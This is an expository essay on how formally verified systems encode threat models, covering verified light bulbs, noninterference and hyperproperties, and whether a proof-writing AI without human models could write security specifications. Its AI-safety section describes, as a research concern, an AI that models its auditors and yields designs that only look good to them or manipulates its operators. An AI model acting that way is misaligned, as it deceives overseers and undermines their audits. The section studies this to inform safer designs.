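# Security specifications as threat models in formally verified systems

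## Verified systems, their assumptions, and a prover without models of people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or a piece of hardware meets a written requirement. The proof covers all inputs, including those no tester would think of, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are tried. Researchers have verified operating system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and network protocols this way, usually because an error there would do serious damage or because attacks are likely.

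A verified system has code, a specification that formally states what the code may do, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker checks each step, so nobody needs to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof. The proof relies on assumptions, for example that the processor works as its manual describes or that other programs call the code correctly.

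Suppose that a programmer writes a function that copies a message of *n* bytes into a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes. A sensible specification would run as follows:

- If *n* is at most 64 and the message does not overlap the buffer, the function finishes without an error.
- Afterwards the first *n* bytes of the buffer equal the message.
- Every other byte of memory has the value it had before.

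The last clause rules out buffer overflows, in which a long message runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites adjacent memory, a classic way to take over a program. A proof of all three clauses is therefore worth having. But if the buffer holds an old 64-byte secret, and the program copies a 10-byte message into it and then sends the whole buffer over the network, the recipient gets 54 bytes of the secret. The proof is still correct, because neither the specification nor the theorem covers who will read the buffer. The last clause even guarantees the leak, because it requires those 54 bytes to stay unchanged.

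Google's Markup, an image editor that came with Android in 2018, had a similar problem. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, recounts how security researchers found in 2023 that Markup's crop function only marked part of a picture as cropped and left the data in the file. A user who had cropped a credit card number out of a photograph might therefore have shared the number anyway. Markup was not formally verified, but a proof that the screen shows the cropped picture would have succeeded. Böhme argues more generally that a formal guarantee covers the listed properties, within one model, under the listed assumptions, and that nobody can be sure of having listed every property that security needs.

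Production software has the same structure on a larger scale. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, along with some experimental additions. The work covers 16,700 lines of Rust code and includes 237,000 lines in Lean, a language for writing specifications and checking proofs. In one small example, from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, they proved that a function given a number *x* smaller than 2 × 3329 finishes without crashing and returns the remainder of *x* divided by 3329. Their version uses two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. The same theorem would hold if a programmer instead wrote "if *x* is at least 3329, subtract 3329". But that version may take slightly longer for some values of *x*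 than for others, and where *x* depends on a secret key, an attacker who can measure the time precisely might learn something about the key.

Timing of this kind is a side channel, a route by which secrets leak through effects that the interface does not list. Ho and colleagues put side channels out of scope; their theorems cover correct results and the absence of crashes. SymCrypt's programmers write in a style meant to keep running time independent of secrets, and they check the compiled program for leaks by separate, informal means. The theorems also assume the correctness of the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and the descriptions of processor instructions that the team transcribed from manufacturers' manuals. AI agents did most of the proof work, but this adds no further assumption because the checker examines every proof. The specifications still need careful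 human review.

### Assumptions with and without an attacker in them

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and observe, and what the system must protect. Van Oorschot (2021), in *Computer Security and the Internet*, asks engineers to also record the threats they leave out of scope. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) defines a threat model mathematically as a process *P* that the attacker cannot alter, some vulnerable processes *Q*₀ to *Q*ₘ, and a property φ that holds when all of them run together. An attacker is then a set of processes that replace the vulnerable ones and make φ fail. The connections between the replaced processes and the rest of the system determine which messages the attacker can read or send.

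Few verified systems come with anything so explicit. They have assumptions instead. In *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*, Yatapanage and Jones (2023) describe these as often hard to identify and hidden in documentation. The theorems can also be hard to understand. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem about the seL4 kernel well enough to teach it.

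Murray and van Oorschot sort the assumptions by who or what they concern. Some concern deployment, and the operator can enforce them, for instance by switching a feature off. An adversary expectation is an assumption about what the attacker can or will do. For example, *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025), on verifying large programs, assumes that the attacker obtains keys by observing or constructing them, never by guessing. A domain hypothesis is an assumption about the environment, such as hardware that works as documented. One reason to separate adversary expectations from domain hypotheses is that a proof gets easier each time its author assumes the attacker lacks some ability, which Murray and van Oorschot call a moral hazard.

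In *Assume but Verify*, Murray, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) apply these headings to their own method, which they introduce with a program that collects confidential numbers and publishes the average once it has at least six. Under adversary expectations, they assume a strong but passive attacker who knows the source code and can observe the program's running time, memory access pattern and branches. One of their domain hypotheses is that the operating system shields the program from the effects of instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then discards. This hypothesis excludes a whole family of attacks, although it doesn't mention an attacker.

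The copying function depends on an assumption that seems even more innocent. The last clause of its specification, that every other byte stays the same, is provable only because the formal model of the machine includes a rule that a memory cell changes only when the processor writes to it. This rule could come from any introductory textbook, but it is also a claim that no attacker can alter memory without getting the processor to write there. Rowhammer showed that this claim is false. In that attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often and so fast that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to write. As Murray and van Oorschot point out, the attack refutes no theorem, because the theorem is still true of the model even though the model does not accurately describe the chip.

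Assumptions can also implicitly limit what an attacker can observe, because an attacker in a formal model can do only what the model includes. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on an ARM processor cannot learn about each other's data. The underlying model describes what each instruction does to registers, memory and a few other pieces of processor state, but it has no clock. The theorem therefore holds only against an attacker who cannot measure time, and readers have to infer this restriction from what the model leaves out.

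Murray and van Oorschot argue more generally that a sound definition of security must specify the adversary. "Secure" might mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an attacker with stated powers of computation and observation. Which attacks a system survives over a period has to be observed, and no proof can establish it in advance. They think non-experts take "proved secure" to mean security against all possible attacks, but a proof is a deduction about a model and can exclude only the attacks that the model can express. A proof can therefore establish security only against an attacker with stated powers, and it depends on real attackers staying within those powers.

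They allow that this description may be separate from the model of the system or part of it. This matters because, if a description of the attacker can consist of ordinary statements about memory and instructions, its author may need to know hardware very well and attackers not at all. But no model contains every physical detail of a chip, so someone has to choose which details to include. According to Murray and van Oorschot, one can judge whether a model matches reality only with respect to the property one wants to prove, and a gap that is harmless for one purpose may be serious for another. After Spectre, a 2018 attack that exploits instructions the processor runs ahead of time, a modeller can add that behaviour to the model, but still has no assurance that some other unusual feature of the processor will not matter later.

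### The case for AI that does not model people

Whether security specifications require knowledge of people matters for a proposal in AI safety research. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged colleagues to put more effort into advanced AI systems that work without models of human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Much safety research instead uses people's approval or behaviour to teach a system what they want.

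Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. In their example, an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers check its designs on invented data before they trust it with the real city. If the system knows only about transit, the engineers' approval is decent evidence that a design is good. If it also has an accurate model of the engineers, a design may look good because it suits their judgement, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and then adjust the system also select, more weakly, for whatever gets past them.

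Possible implementation errors give them a further reason to build the prover without models of people. A system with a good psychological model of its operators could use it to manipulate them if a bug led it to do so. If a programmer gets the sign of an objective wrong, the result is likely to be far worse when the objective concerns human welfare than when it concerns abstract puzzles.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics problems and inspect its internals to make sure it considers nothing else. Hubinger expected large benefits if such a system could solve problems like protein folding, but warned that it might still build other models that reason about more than those problems. It also could not help researchers align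 other AI systems with human wishes, since that work requires reasoning about people, and the technology it produced might make dangerous AI easier to build.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the main counterargument in a conversation with Garrabrant that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Supervising how a system thinks, and not just its results, teaches the system about its supervisors, so a ban on human models would rule out a kind of oversight that could make the system much safer. Shah also doubted that a system that knew so little about people could do many useful tasks.

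Kumar and Garrabrant raised the problem of usefulness themselves. They wrote that without human models, useful tasks must first be turned into "well-specified, human-independent tasks", and only by humans or systems that do not model humans. Theorem proving is one of their examples of a task already in that form, and they ask how solving it would lead to a better future. They add that explicit specifications usually omit something people care about, and even a puzzle contains a little information about whoever set it.

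A prover without models of people looks promising for verifying software. It would be an AI system that finds proofs but holds no model of human beliefs, aims or behaviour. Given code and a specification, it would return a proof. The audit would be about as independent as an audit can be, because a proof checker has no preferences that the prover could exploit. Such a prover remains hypothetical, since the language models that now write proofs learned from human text, which Kumar and Garrabrant consider a likely source of human models. If one were built, the specification would have to supply any knowledge of people that the proof needed. A security specification limits what attackers can do, and attackers are people, so the question is whether writing one requires knowledge of adversaries that the prover would lack.

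### Four kinds of knowledge

"Knowledge of adversaries" covers too many different things for a single answer. Van Oorschot describes a hotel safe that lets guests choose their own combination and locks after three wrong guesses until the hotel's maintenance staff reset it. A guest who thinks only about the keypad will conclude that a thief gets three tries. Interface knowledge means knowing every operation through which an outsider can act on a system or receive output from it. Here that includes the maintenance staff's ability to reset the lock. Physical knowledge means knowing how the device behaves beyond its documented interface. On an old safe, for example, the worn keys show which digits guests press most.

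Knowledge of stakes means knowing what the owners want protected, from whom, and which disclosures they accept. In another of van Oorschot's examples, nobody may be inside a house without a family member, and only the family may carry things out. Inspecting the doors and windows would not reveal this rule, and the family next door may well give the cleaner a key to come in alone. The threshold of six in the averaging program is a similar rule, because somebody had to decide that an average over six people reveals little enough to be acceptable.

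The remaining kind of knowledge is about incentives, which include what attackers want, how much time and money they will spend to get it, and whether they will cooperate. A burglar who plans to sell a television will not spend a month digging a tunnel to reach it, but one who has heard about a diamond collection might, and might recruit a friend from the alarm company. A prover without models of people could have full information about reset procedures and worn keys, but someone else would have to supply the house rule and an estimate of how much time and money the burglar would spend.

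## A verified light bulb whose specification mentions no attacker

If a security specification had to list attacks, a prover without models of people would always depend on someone who knew what attackers do. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that nobody needs to list the attacks in one large class, those in which an outsider gets a system to run code of the outsider's choosing. After such an attack, the system may do almost anything. Chlipala's example of a system that resists these attacks is a light bulb.

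### One theorem from the network to the processor

In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter, Chlipala and colleagues (2021) describe a small computer that switches a light bulb on and off on commands from a network. They verified the application program, the device drivers that operate attached equipment, the compiler and the processor, which uses RISC-V, an instruction set also used in commercial chips. All these parts exist as one mathematical object inside Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Coq checked the proof that the whole object behaves correctly. Earlier projects that verified several layers together had simplified the task, for instance by inventing easier instruction sets or using unrealistic input and output.

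*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a device first built with a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC. The team then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written inside Coq, and showed that each worked with the conventional version of the other. This gives some evidence that the formal parts behave like real ones, which no proof inside Coq could supply. The verified processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration.

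According to Chlipala, the light bulb's specification simply explains how its network protocol should work. One can write such a specification as a predicate on traces. A trace is a list, in order, of everything that has passed between the system and the outside world, and a predicate is a condition that each trace either meets or fails. A toy version for a light bulb might have these rules:

- After a valid "on" or "off" command, the device may set the switch to match, once.
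- The device never touches the switch otherwise.
- The device sends nothing to the network.

A trace in which the device receives "on" and turns the light on meets the rules. If it receives a malformed packet and turns the light on, the trace fails. The theorem then has the following form:

For every sequence of incoming packets, and every trace *t* that the modelled system can produce in response, Good(*t*) holds.

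This theorem covers attackers without mentioning them, because "every sequence of incoming packets" includes whatever an attacker might send. The implicit threat model is that outsiders can send anything, in any order, but can do nothing else to the device.

The proofs about SymCrypt assume a correct compiler and an accurate transcription of the processor manuals. Erbsen and colleagues included the compiler and the processor in their proof. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an earlier post, Chlipala explains why proving more parts can leave an auditor with less to trust. Suppose an application programmer believes that reading the 101st element of a 100-element list returns a safe default value. In C this is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may translate the program in any way, even deleting safety checks. Separate proofs about the application and the compiler could both succeed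 using different definitions of the language, and the combination would still be dangerous. A single proof covering both cannot be completed if the mismatch affects the final theorem. An auditor therefore doesn't have to read the definitions of the programming language and the instruction set, which are often far longer than the program's specification.

The auditor still has to trust the specification at the top, the formal meaning of the processor's description language at the bottom, Coq's checker, and some standard axioms. Chlipala calls the result a proof of "all digital parts", but the paper's list of verified parts does not include the Ethernet card. The proof also doesn't cover the tools that turn the processor design into an FPGA configuration, since they work below the bottom specification.

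### Why the proof excludes injected code

Attackers have many ways to get their own code into a system. A buffer overflow may put machine code where the processor will run it. In an SQL injection, user input ends up as part of a database command. With return-oriented programming, attackers don't even need to bring code, because they stitch together fragments of the program that is already there. Chlipala points out that engineers cannot list techniques that nobody has invented yet. His argument gets around this as follows:

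1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program could produce. Call it BAD.
2. Suppose that some input lets an attacker run arbitrary code on the system.
3. The attacker can then send a program for BAD, and the system will do BAD.
4. So there is an input for which the system violates its specification.
5. A proof that the system meets its specification for every input rules this out, so no such input exists.

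Chlipala illustrates this with an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the correct sum for every request, or only that every output be positive. He considers either enough to rule out code injection, since an attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the service return zero. Whoever writes the specification only has to describe what the service should do, and may never have heard of code injection.

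Suppose that the light bulb's driver copies each packet into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. To show that all traces are good, the prover must work out what is in memory after the copy. A 100-byte packet overwrites 36 bytes beyond the buffer, and these may include the address of the code that the processor will run next. The prover then cannot show that the switch behaves correctly, so the proof fails at the copy even if the prover never considers that someone might send such a packet on purpose.

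The argument needs a theorem about the whole system. The specification of the copying function in the introduction starts with "If *n* is at most 64" and doesn't cover longer messages. Its proof would still be correct if a program passed the function 100-byte packets straight from the network, but an attacker could inject code into that program. The light bulb's proof also covers the calling code, so it has to show that every message fits. In *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen (2023) recommends generally proving both sides of every interface, then stating a final theorem that doesn't refer to the internal interfaces.

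The argument is valid for a theorem of this kind and an attacker who gains full control over what the system does. It covers techniques that no one has thought of, which is an advantage over any list of known attacks. But Chlipala extends it to attacks that give much less control, where it is weaker.

### Harm that the specification allows

Suppose the adding service stores its answers for reuse, and a malformed request can replace the stored answer to 3 + 4 with any other positive number. An attacker could then make the service return 9 to customers who ask for 3 + 4. The service could still be proved to output only positive numbers, because the attacker can change an answer but cannot upload a program that returns zero. A proof of the stricter specification, which requires the correct sum for every request, would fail.

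Chlipala writes that if an attacker can overwrite stored state, then "presumably" either the state was unimportant or the attacker can easily break the specification. The stored answer is a counterexample when the specification is loose, because it matters a great deal to the customer but tampering with it doesn't violate the specification.

The loose specification doesn't exclude every case of arbitrary code execution. Suppose the service runs any program a customer sends, using an interpreter confined so that it can only return a number, and replaces any number below 1 with 1 before sending it out. One could prove that this service outputs only positive numbers, but a stranger could still use the owner's computer to crack passwords. Chlipala's argument doesn't apply here because he assumes that injected code controls the outputs.

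The light bulb shows why the trace has to include everything the device sends. Chlipala says the bulb's specification rules out a takeover in which a crafted packet makes the bulb join a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that an attacker commands. If the toy rules covered only the switch, they would still exclude a full takeover, since a hijacker could flip the switch at will. But they would allow a driver bug that forwarded malformed packets to any address the sender chose. An attacker could then use thousands of these bulbs to flood a website while each bulb still switched on and off correctly. The toy rules exclude this attack because they also forbid the bulb from sending anything.

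The toy rules are also weak because a device that never does anything satisfies them. An attacker who found a packet that froze the light bulb would break none of them. Ruling this out requires a guarantee that something will happen. Erbsen's thesis includes such a guarantee for a later networked server, whose machine code is proven to "always eventually satisfy a trace predicate".

The more freedom a specification leaves a system, the more harm the system can do without violating it. Chlipala argues that an online shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating its last order would violate even a loose rule against exceeding the customer's credit limit, because that order could be very large. That seems right for this bug. However, a seller of overpriced headphones who could influence the agent's choices would rather have it buy one pair at a time, well within the limit. A stricter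 rule requiring the customer's explicit approval for every order would block those purchases unless the customer approved them. Recognizing that the loose rule is inadequate requires knowing what the customer would object to, and it helps to know how a dishonest seller makes money.

This limits how far the argument applies to advanced AI. Chlipala sees a relatively clear path to powerful AI systems that resist subversion, because any useful specification forbids something. But he concedes that people would give such systems so much latitude that no concise specification could capture what they should do. He claims protection against poisoned training data only when the components that learn from data are implementation details that the specification doesn't mention.

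### Attacks below the model

Suppose someone with physical access to the light bulb's FPGA loads a different processor through its configuration port. The new processor runs the original program faithfully until a particular packet arrives, then obeys whoever sent it. This attacker has all the freedom that Chlipala's argument requires, and can make the device violate its specification on command. The proof is still valid because it is about a processor whose design stays fixed. The attacker injected the new behavior by reconfiguring the FPGA, an operation the model doesn't include.

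A sudden drop in supply voltage might have a similar effect on a smaller scale if it made the processor skip the instruction that checks a packet's length. A model of digital logic does not represent voltage, so the theorem would still be true of the model, as with Rowhammer.

Chlipala recognises that engineers have to choose a level at which the model stops, because they could question the compiler, then the processor, and continue down to quantum mechanics. The light bulb's proof extends further down than most and excludes attacks through compiler bugs and processor design errors that would change the bulb's behaviour. It can't exclude attacks on the levels below its model. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats verification as one layer of defence among several, because side channels remain open to attackers.

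### A leak that leaves the trace unchanged

Unlike the light bulb, its successor has secrets it could leak. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a server against a specification of its inputs and outputs, written in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic-curve cryptography. They built the server into a garage-door opener that should obey only the holder of a certain private key.

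A much cruder door opener might expect a secret code of 8 bytes, compare the code it receives with the secret one byte at a time, and stop at the first difference. Its specification requires that the door open only after a packet with the correct code, and the program meets it. An attacker who guesses blindly faces 256⁸ possible codes, about 18 billion billion. But a wrong guess takes slightly longer to reject when its first byte is right. If the attacker can measure the delay reliably, finding each byte in turn takes at most 256 attempts, so finding the whole code takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048. Every trace of this attack satisfies the specification, including the last, in which the attacker sends the correct code and the door opens.

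Chlipala concedes this limit, writing that people sometimes realise they have overlooked "additional dimensions of top-level specification", such as the leakage of secrets through timing. Adding a clock to the traces would not be enough, because the leak shows up when one compares runs with different secret codes, and a predicate applies to one trace at a time. The specification would also have to cover how the processor makes running time depend on data. In the light bulb's proof, nobody has to check the definition of the instruction set, because errors in it can't affect the theorem. This is true only of the behaviour the theorem covers, as Chlipala notes, so a definition that is adequate for switching lights could still be useless for timing.

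### What the light bulb's authors had to know

Functional correctness lets engineers specify which outputs are acceptable instead of trying to anticipate every way an attacker might get in. For the light bulb, this mostly required knowledge of the interfaces: the format of valid commands, how the Ethernet card passes on packets, and everything the device can send or switch. The authors also needed a detailed account of digital hardware, but far less than full knowledge of its physics. Among the constructed attacks, the one through the configuration port relies on a gap in interface knowledge, while the voltage drop and the timing leak rely on physical behaviour that the model leaves out.

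No knowledge of incentives went into the theorem, which holds for every packet, whether it comes from a criminal or a faulty router. A prover with no model of people could therefore have found the proof, and someone who knew the protocol but nothing about hackers could have written the specification.

The light bulb's specification reflects so little knowledge of the stakes that it is easy to miss. The bulb lacks the cryptographic protocol that its successor, a garage-door opener, uses to recognise an owner, so anyone who can send it a valid packet may turn it on. That is sensible for a demonstration on a laboratory bench. The same rule would be just as easy to prove for a garage-door opener, but it would be unacceptable because strangers could open the garage. The opener needed a private key because someone knew that owners don't want this.

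## Noninterference and hyperproperties

Leaks like the crude door opener's show up only by comparing runs. The standard specification for ruling them out is noninterference, which requires that changing secret inputs changes nothing an observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), and several systems discussed later, starting with the seL4 kernel, rely on some version of it.

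Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a machine that has a state, accepts commands from users, and shows each user an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Write see(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*, and *w* − *G* for what remains of *w* after deleting every command from a group of users *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if

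see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *w* − *G*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′.

In words, the users in *G*′ see exactly what they would have seen if nobody in *G* had touched the system.

Suppose that Alice can set a secret bit *h*, and that Bob can set a public bit *l* and run a program that sends him a bit *x*. Both *h* and *l* start at 0, and neither user can do anything else. Here is a program called Branch:

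```
x := 0
if h = 1 then x := 1
send x
```

And here is one called Overwrite:

```
x := h
if l = 1 then x := 1 else x := 0
send x
```

If Alice sets *h* to 1 and Bob then runs Branch, he receives 1. Without Alice's command he receives 0, so Branch violates noninterference, even though it never copies *h* into *x*. Overwrite copies *h* into *x* but satisfies noninterference because it replaces the value before sending it. The value Bob receives depends only on *l*, which only he can set, so deleting Alice's commands from any sequence doesn't change what he sees.

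For a deterministic program that takes inputs and returns an output, there is a simpler form. Let *P*(*l*, *h*) be the public output of a program with public input *l* and secret input *h*. Noninterference then means that

*P*(*l*, *h*) = *P*(*l*, *h*′) for all *l*, *h* and *h*′.

Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that this form protects secret data, whereas event-based definitions protect the fact that a secret event happened.

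The formula gives the attacker only two powers. "For all *l*" means that they may choose any public input, and the equals sign means that they see the whole public output. Their aims and skill don't matter, because even with unlimited computing power they have no difference to analyse. Goguen and Meseguer criticised some earlier models for failing to handle several users working together. Under their definition, if each user in *G*′ sees the same thing with or without *G*, then pooling what they see gives them nothing new. Whoever writes the specification therefore doesn't need to know whether attackers will cooperate, as long as all of them belong to *G*′. If Alice colludes with Bob by phone, the theorem doesn't cover this, because the model leaves out anything users learn outside the system.

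### Comparing two runs

No single run of Branch reveals the leak. Suppose a trace records the secret bit and the bit that Bob receives. Branch has two possible traces, "secret 0, sent 0" and "secret 1, sent 1". A program that always sends 0 is secure and can produce the first trace, and a program that always sends 1 is also secure and can produce the second. A predicate on single traces, such as the one in the light bulb's specification, has to accept both traces if it accepts these two programs, so it can't reject Branch.

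In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general account of such requirements. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's full set of traces is one of those sets, so the test applies to all its possible runs together. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because a slow run may be acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

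Two runs, one with *h* = 0 and one with *h* = 1, are enough to show that Branch leaks. A hyperproperty is 2-safety if every violation shows up in at most two finite runs and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. Some requirements need more runs. If a system splits a secret into five shares and outputs one share per run, it may take five runs to show that it can reveal the whole secret.

For 2-safety, an ordinary verification tool can do the comparison. The trick is to put two copies of the program into one, with new names for the variables in the copy. Leaving out the send commands, Branch becomes:

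```
x := 0
if h = 1 then x := 1
x' := 0
if h' = 1 then x' := 1
```

The tool then tries to prove that if *l* = *l*′ at the start, *x* = *x*′ at the end, whatever *h* and *h*′ are. This is a claim about each run of the combined program. It is false for Branch, and the counterexample *h* = 0, *h*′ = 1 shows the leak. The proof succeeds for Overwrite. Clarkson and Schneider trace this construction, known as self-composition, to Barthe and colleagues, and prove that running *k* copies side by side turns any *k*-safety hyperproperty into an ordinary safety property, one that a single finite run can violate.

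Other researchers have made such comparisons easier to write and check. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, a specification language whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* used self-composition so that existing tools for checking industrial designs could handle a larger class of hyperproperties. None of this work requires the tool to have any information about people.

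### When a correct implementation adds a leak

Engineers often begin with a specification that leaves some choices open and let the implementation settle them, which is called refinement. Refinement removes possible traces and adds none, so it preserves every trace property, but it can violate a hyperproperty. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever *h* is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. An implementation that always outputs *h* refines this specification but leaks the secret.

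The same thing could happen in an operating system whose specification lets it give a program any free page of memory. An implementation might pick an even-numbered page when a secret bit is 0 and an odd-numbered page when it is 1. A reviewer who checked each allocation separately would find that the page had been free, as the specification requires.

One remedy is a stricter requirement, observational determinism, under which runs that look the same to the observer at the start must continue to look the same. The system that outputs 0, 1 or *h* fails this requirement before anyone implements it, because two runs with the same public start can produce different outputs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves all safety hyperproperties, including observational determinism. But observational determinism also forbids harmless visible variation, for example from a scheduler that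 picks the next task at random. Compilers settle open choices too, which raises the question of whether the CompCert compiler preserves hyperproperties.

### Labels, observables and permitted flows

Before anyone can prove noninterference, someone has to decide which inputs are secret. Suppose a hospital labels diagnoses secret and appointment times public. A proof might show that the appointment screen never depends on the diagnosis field. But a receptionist who sees that a patient visits the cancer ward every week can still guess the diagnosis, because a doctor scheduled the visits based on it. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude this problem of inferring forbidden information from permitted information. Only someone who knows something about hospitals and what patients want to keep private would notice that appointment times are mislabeled.

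The specification's author also decides what counts as visible. The self-composition check compares values after both copies have finished. Suppose a program runs forever if *h* = 1 and otherwise sends 0. It passes because no run with *h* = 1 finishes, yet Bob can learn *h* by noticing that no answer comes. The program fails once the author adds whether it finishes to the list of observables. Murray and Ernst, whose averaging program appears in the introduction, also list the program's branches and memory addresses, so constant-time programming can be checked by comparing two runs as well. Knowing whether a list is complete for a real chip requires physical knowledge that the proof doesn't provide.

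Finally, someone has to specify who may affect whom. Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of noninterference requirements. A military policy might forbid users with a high clearance from interfering with users with a lower one. Another policy might only require that no one but a security officer can change permissions. Goguen and Meseguer stress that organisations have different needs, and divide the work into four stages: finding out what a community needs, expressing this as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the proof purely mathematical. A prover without models of people could do the proof, but it could not find out what the community needs.

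### A PIN checker has to leak something

No useful PIN checker satisfies noninterference, because whether a guess opens the account depends on the secret PIN. As Sabelfeld and Sands note, even a failed attempt reveals that the guess was wrong. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2001) describe this leak as small, since a failure only marginally narrows the search. With 10,000 equally likely PINs, a wrong first guess leaves 9,999. The PIN holds about 13.3 bits of information, and a first guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average.

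If the checker allows three tries, a guesser who tries three different PINs succeeds with probability 3 in 10,000. Whether that is low enough depends on the stakes. A bank may well accept it, because a thief who steals a card with access to 500 dollars would gain an average of 15 cents by guessing. A journalist whose phone holds the names of informants may find the same probability too high. The bank might also change its mind if someone could try three PINs on each of a million accounts, since about 300 of them would open.

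Deliberately releasing secret information is known as declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a definition called delimited release, in which the author names an expression whose value the program may reveal. The proof then compares only runs in which that expression has the same value. For the PIN checker the expression is "the guess equals the PIN", and the requirement for one attempt is as follows:

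If guess *g* is right for both PINs *p* and *p*′, or wrong for both, then *P*(*g*, *p*) = *P*(*g*, *p*′).

A checker that reports only whether a guess is right meets this requirement, but one that also reports when the first digit is right does not. The guess 1000 is wrong whether the secret is 1234 or 2999, but the second checker reports a correct first digit only for 1234.

However, a checker that allows unlimited attempts also meets the requirement on every attempt, and 10,000 attempts are always enough to find the PIN. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar gap in a policy that lets a shop reveal four digits of a card number per purchase. If the policy doesn't restrict who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. They therefore classify policies by what a program may release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens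 and when it happens, and the limit of three tries falls under the last of these.

Another gap is that delimited release ignores limits on the attacker's computing power. Suppose the policy permits the release of an encrypted secret, and different secrets always produce different ciphertexts. Delimited release then accepts a program that publishes the secret itself, as Sabelfeld and Sands show, because any two runs with equal ciphertexts also have equal secrets. The definition treats a ciphertext as no safer than the secret, which is true only against an attacker who can decrypt it. To distinguish the two, the specification needs an assumption about what attackers can compute.

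Murray and Ernst separate the decision about which releases to allow from the proof. Their tool first checks that a program releases secret information only at marked places, then checks each marked release against a written policy. One of their test programs is a server for sealed-bid auctions, whose policy is that no client may learn anything about the highest bid until the auction closes. Whoever wrote this rule presumably understood why early disclosure would spoil an auction, but the tool can apply the rule without that information.

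The figure of 3 in 10,000 also assumes that every PIN is equally common among customers. If customers choose their own PINs, a thief should try the three most popular, and the probability of success is the combined share of customers who use them. If, for illustration, 6% choose 1234, 2% choose 1111 and 1% choose 0000, the thief's chance rises to 9%, which is 300 times the original figure, and about 90,000 of the million accounts would open. A prover without models of people would lack these shares, even though they describe customers rather than thieves.

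Clarkson, Myers and Schneider model how an attacker's beliefs change as they watch a program run, and measure a leak by how accurate those beliefs become. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies this approach by refusing a query if the answer would lead the attacker to assign a probability above 0.15 to the true secret. A refusal can also leak information, so the system has to apply the test to every possible secret. A program could do these calculations, but someone would have to supply the initial beliefs and choose the 0.15 threshold. If the secret is a PIN, a bank could avoid estimating its customers' habits by issuing PINs at random, though it would probably do so only after realising that customers choose badly.

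### Secrets that may leave by one route only

Some systems may release information only through a designated component. The main example in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. Plaintext arrives at a component called Red. The body of each message then goes through an encryption unit, Crypto, while the header goes through a Bypass because network switches need to read it. A component called Black combines the two and sends the result. The policy is called intransitive because Red may pass information to Crypto and Bypass, and both may pass information to Black, but Red may not pass information to Black directly.

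The original definition of noninterference doesn't work here. It tests whether Red interferes with Black by deleting all of Red's actions and checking whether Black's output changes. The deleted actions include messages that Crypto has properly encrypted, so the output changes and even a correct device fails. If the specification instead allows Red to affect Black, a device with a wire straight from Red to Black also passes.

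The solution, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, considers what happens after each action. Suppose Red submits message A, Crypto encrypts it, and Red then submits message B. The test deletes B but keeps A, because Crypto acted after A and may have passed it on. Black's output must be the same with or without B.

Specialists needed several attempts to get this right. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a treatment of such policies in 1982. Rushby calls it incorrect, and they revised it themselves in their next paper. Rushby also argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for verifying these policies was wrong, and because of this history he had a computer check the proof of his own theorem. The difficulty was in expressing a simple diagram of permitted routes as a formula, and had nothing to do with attackers.

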